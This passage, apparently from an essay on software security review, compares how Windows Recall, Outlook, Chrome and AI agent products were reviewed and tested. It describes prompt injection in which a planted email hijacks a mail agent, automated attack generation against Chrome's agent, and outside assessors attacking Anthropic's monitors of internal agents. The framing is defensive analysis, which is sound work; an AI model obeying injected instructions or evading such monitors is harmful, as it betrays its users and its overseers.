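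### Windows Recall

Recall, a Windows feature, regularly saves screenshots and makes them searchable. Its launch is a well-documented case of outsiders prompting changes to an AI feature's security before release, though Recall isn't an agent because it doesn't act on the user's behalf.

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release a preview on 18 June with a new line of computers, the Copilot+ PCs. *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC* describes how Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, got the software to run on a computer without the AI chip it was meant for. According to the summary of the findings in Willison (2024), *1st June 2024*, Recall saved the text from each screenshot in a database on the computer, so malware could steal a huge amount of valuable information from a single file. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released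 a tool called TotalRecall that extracted this information.

On 7 June, Microsoft announced three changes in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to prove they were present, through the Windows Hello sign-in system, before searching. Microsoft would also encrypt the database and decrypt the pictures only after the user signed in. Six days later, it postponed the release and decided to give Recall first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions.

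Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (September 2024) describes a redesign that went further. Recall would keep its data and encryption keys in an "enclave", a protected area of memory that even an administrator can't read, and users could remove Recall completely. An internal team had spent months reviewing and attacking the design, and an outside security company had done its own review and tests.

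Windows Insiders received the first preview of Recall on 22 November 2024, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). General release followed on 25 April 2025, just over ten months after the date originally planned, although Microsoft still labelled Recall a preview in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025). People in the European Economic Area had to wait longer.

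Recall increased what malware already running on a victim's computer could steal. A password stealer that once got whatever was on the disk could now also get a record of what the user had read and typed. Microsoft could have dismissed the original findings with the usual argument that the attacker already needed malware on the computer. But an exclusion that made sense before a feature existed may need to be reconsidered once the feature puts so much private data in one place. A developer who connects an agent to a mailbox has a similar reason to reconsider old exclusions.

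Published sources don't establish how thoroughly Microsoft had reviewed Recall's first design. Its June posts describe no security review like the one in September, but the company may have done one without mentioning it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash* (2025) recounts complaints that Microsoft had rushed Recall and skipped a proper Insider phase. An outsider found the readable database within two weeks of the announcement.

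In 2026, Hagenah reported a way to extract the redesigned Recall's contents using a standard Windows account. His new tool collected the information after the enclave had decrypted and released it. He didn't break the encryption or the enclave, and he praised both. Microsoft replied that this wasn't a vulnerability, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* explains that the tool uses only what Windows already does, and that a full fix would probably mean rebuilding part of the system's foundations.

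Microsoft's answer is consistent with its published criteria. In October 2024, a month after it described the redesign, it added enclaves to the list of security boundaries it intends to fix, but only for data that the enclave hasn't shared. The redesign still helped, because malware can no longer just copy a readable file. It didn't guarantee protection against malware on users' own computers, though a user who had read only Microsoft's statement that "you are always in control" might have expected it to.

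### Macros, extensions and permission

In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg warned that office macros, which are small programs inside documents, could leak data. They also described administrators who opened documents from untrusted sources while logged in with full privileges. The mail agent has much the same problem, because it reads a stranger's text while holding its owner's permissions.

Gates's example of choosing security over features was a change to Outlook that stopped viruses from spreading by email. The Register countered that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to stop Outlook from launching malicious programs automatically. The change removed a dangerous default, so it didn't depend on people recognising a bad attachment.

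Developers of agents can't copy that solution exactly. Office can open a document with its macros switched off because it can tell the macros from the text. A mail agent has no such way to separate instructions from the rest of an email, but its developer can still remove the dangerous default by preventing the agent from sending attachments or writing to new addresses on its own.

Browser extensions are a better parallel for permissions. Chromium's developers don't treat a malicious extension as a browser flaw just because it is installed. Under Chromium's *Security FAQ*, one condition for a valid report is that the attacker can add the extension without direct access to the user's profile. Anthropic took a similar view of Claude Desktop Extensions. The comparison works better for a single harmful tool than for legitimate tools that are dangerous only in combination.

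Chromium's developers also accept some responsibility for how their prompts work. They want to know if a website can get a user to accept a prompt without having a chance to decide, for instance because the user was holding down the Enter key. This is stricter than Microsoft's approach to User Account Control, so even mature products don't share one standard for consent.

In version 105, Chrome also stopped warning about every download of a given file type unless the type is exceptionally dangerous, meaning that a file can compromise a computer even if the user never opens it. For other types, Chrome relies more on checks of the particular file and website. Developers of agents face the same choice when they decide which actions need an approval prompt, and the low refusal rates in the user studies suggest that they should be at least as selective.

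### Faster releases and new kinds of review

Microsoft has since extended its Security Development Lifecycle to AI. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that model updates, new tools and changes in agents' behaviour outpace traditional reviews, which leaves less time for testing and observing long-term effects. The additions include threat modelling for AI, protection of an agent's memory, separate identities for agents and ways to shut a system down safely. Microsoft had not yet published the detailed guidance when it announced them in February. By April, it was also planning to use advanced AI models in the process to find vulnerabilities and develop fixes, which might make up for some of the lost time.

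The old Final Security Review needed a stable product, with few changes expected before release. Agents rarely go unchanged long enough for such a review. Test results for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic released a system card for its successor, Opus 5.5, in late September. A developer who started a six-month review of an Opus 5 agent in July would have had a newer model to consider before the halfway point. Keeping the old model would make the review more meaningful, but the agent could miss out on better resistance to prompt injection.

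Google's Chrome team chose to adjust some protections after release. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the first version tracked only the websites where the agent may act, without the planned separate list of those it may only read. Parker's reason is that it is hard to get the balance right before seeing how the restrictions affect people's tasks. This is a reasonable argument about convenience, but it left the first users with a simpler protection than the full design describes.

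Chrome's testing is more continuous than anything in the 2005 process. An automated system builds malicious websites, starting with attacks that security researchers wrote and using language models to generate more. It prioritizes attacks through advertisements and social media posts, which can reach many people, and attacks that could do lasting harm. Engineers see how each change to the product affects the attack success rate. Google Cloud says Chrome's history also marks the pages an agent opened in the background, so employees can check what the agent did.

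Some AI companies have also let outside assessors work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to internal systems, staff and documents. Regulators of banks and nuclear plants have long used on-site inspectors.

The first two AI assessments were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the intrusion at Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

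Both companies have since expanded the practice. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees had this kind of access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

These assessors are more independent than the Microsoft staff who carried out Final Security Reviews, but they have been studying a different problem. Charnock and colleagues focus on how AI companies use and control their own agents internally. An assessor could find a serious weakness in OpenAI's internal monitoring without ever testing whether a planted email can hijack a customer's agent.

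| Stage | Established software | Agent products |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Microsoft required a threat model for each component | Microsoft has added threat modelling for AI; Google has published much of Chrome's design |
| Testing | Code review, scanning and fuzzing, with attack tests of major versions near the end | Repeated automated attacks, and public competitions for some models |
| Release decision | A separate team reviewed a stable version two to six months before completion | Often a limited preview, with protections that may still be changing |
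| Outside audit | Microsoft could add outside reviewers for a major version | Third-party testing found for 3 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index; embedded assessors mostly study internal use |
| Patching | Usually monthly for Windows; automatic for Chrome | Fast fixes on the developer's servers, but retraining a model may only make an attack less likely to work |
| Public notice | Security bulletins, and published exclusions for Windows from 2018 | Warnings at release and some system cards; inconsistent use of CVEs |

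The left-hand column describes two of the largest software companies, which had years to develop these practices. Plenty of ordinary software never had a separate security team or a final review. The right-hand column also relies heavily on large companies, because they publish the most.

### Weaker review or more public testing

Agents arguably get weaker review than mature software did. Microsoft itself says that reviews have less time, and Chrome's agent launched with a simplified version of one of its main protections. Developers also release agents that are vulnerable to prompt injection, which they can't fix. Under the 2005 process, a product team could require a period without newly reported flaws before release. A developer who set that condition for prompt injection might never release an agent. OpenAI has published no threshold even for removing its warning labels.

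There is also a good case that agents get more public testing than early software did. Microsoft set out its threat categories in an internal document in 1999, and it didn't publish its Windows severity thresholds until 2018. By contrast, Google offered up to $20,000 for serious flaws in Chrome's agent while the feature was still new. Outsiders have made hundreds of thousands of attempts to attack named models in competitions. Some developers also publish attack success rates in system cards when they release a model, and nobody offered Outlook customers anything similar in the 1990s.

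Both claims can be true because they compare agents with different earlier products. An agent released in 2026 can have had less review than Windows Server 2003 and far more public testing than Windows 95. It is also fairly easy to improve on Windows 95, because developers in the 1990s had little experience of attacks over the internet, while today's developers have decades of it and admit that attacks are coming.

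More public testing doesn't fully make up for less review. Lipner and Howard thought that attacking a nearly finished product was a poor way to make it secure, and used such tests to judge whether the earlier work had succeeded. If the testers found many flaws, the team was supposed to revisit the design and other earlier work, since fixing only those flaws would leave the cause in place. By that standard, a competition in which attackers beat every model is a reason to change what agents are allowed to do, not just to train the models on the winning attacks.

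Agent developers have an excuse for relying on attack tests. Lipner and Howard preferred threat modelling, code review and automated tools, but a reviewer can't read through a language model's parameters to find what makes it follow instructions in a malicious email. Automated attack testing is the nearest equivalent to fuzzing, but fuzzing often leads programmers to a specific error they can correct, while a successful injection may lead only to more training that makes such attacks succeed less often.

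Nobody has run a controlled comparison of agent feature reviews and earlier software reviews, and it would be hard to do. The number of reported flaws depends on how many people are looking, and far more people look for flaws in a famous AI product than looked at most software in 1999. Companies also publish the steps of their reviews much more often than the results. A fairer test would compare agent features with ordinary features from the same company, by counting the flaws that reviewers found before release and those that outsiders found in the year after. Large developers probably already have most of the records needed.

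The older methods still suit much of the mail agent. The code that limits its recipients, blocks unapproved attachments and keeps it away from other files is ordinary software. Programmers can scan, review and fuzz it, and a separate team can delay the release until it works. That review would remain useful if the developer switched to a new model, as long as the limits and the tools they control stayed the same.
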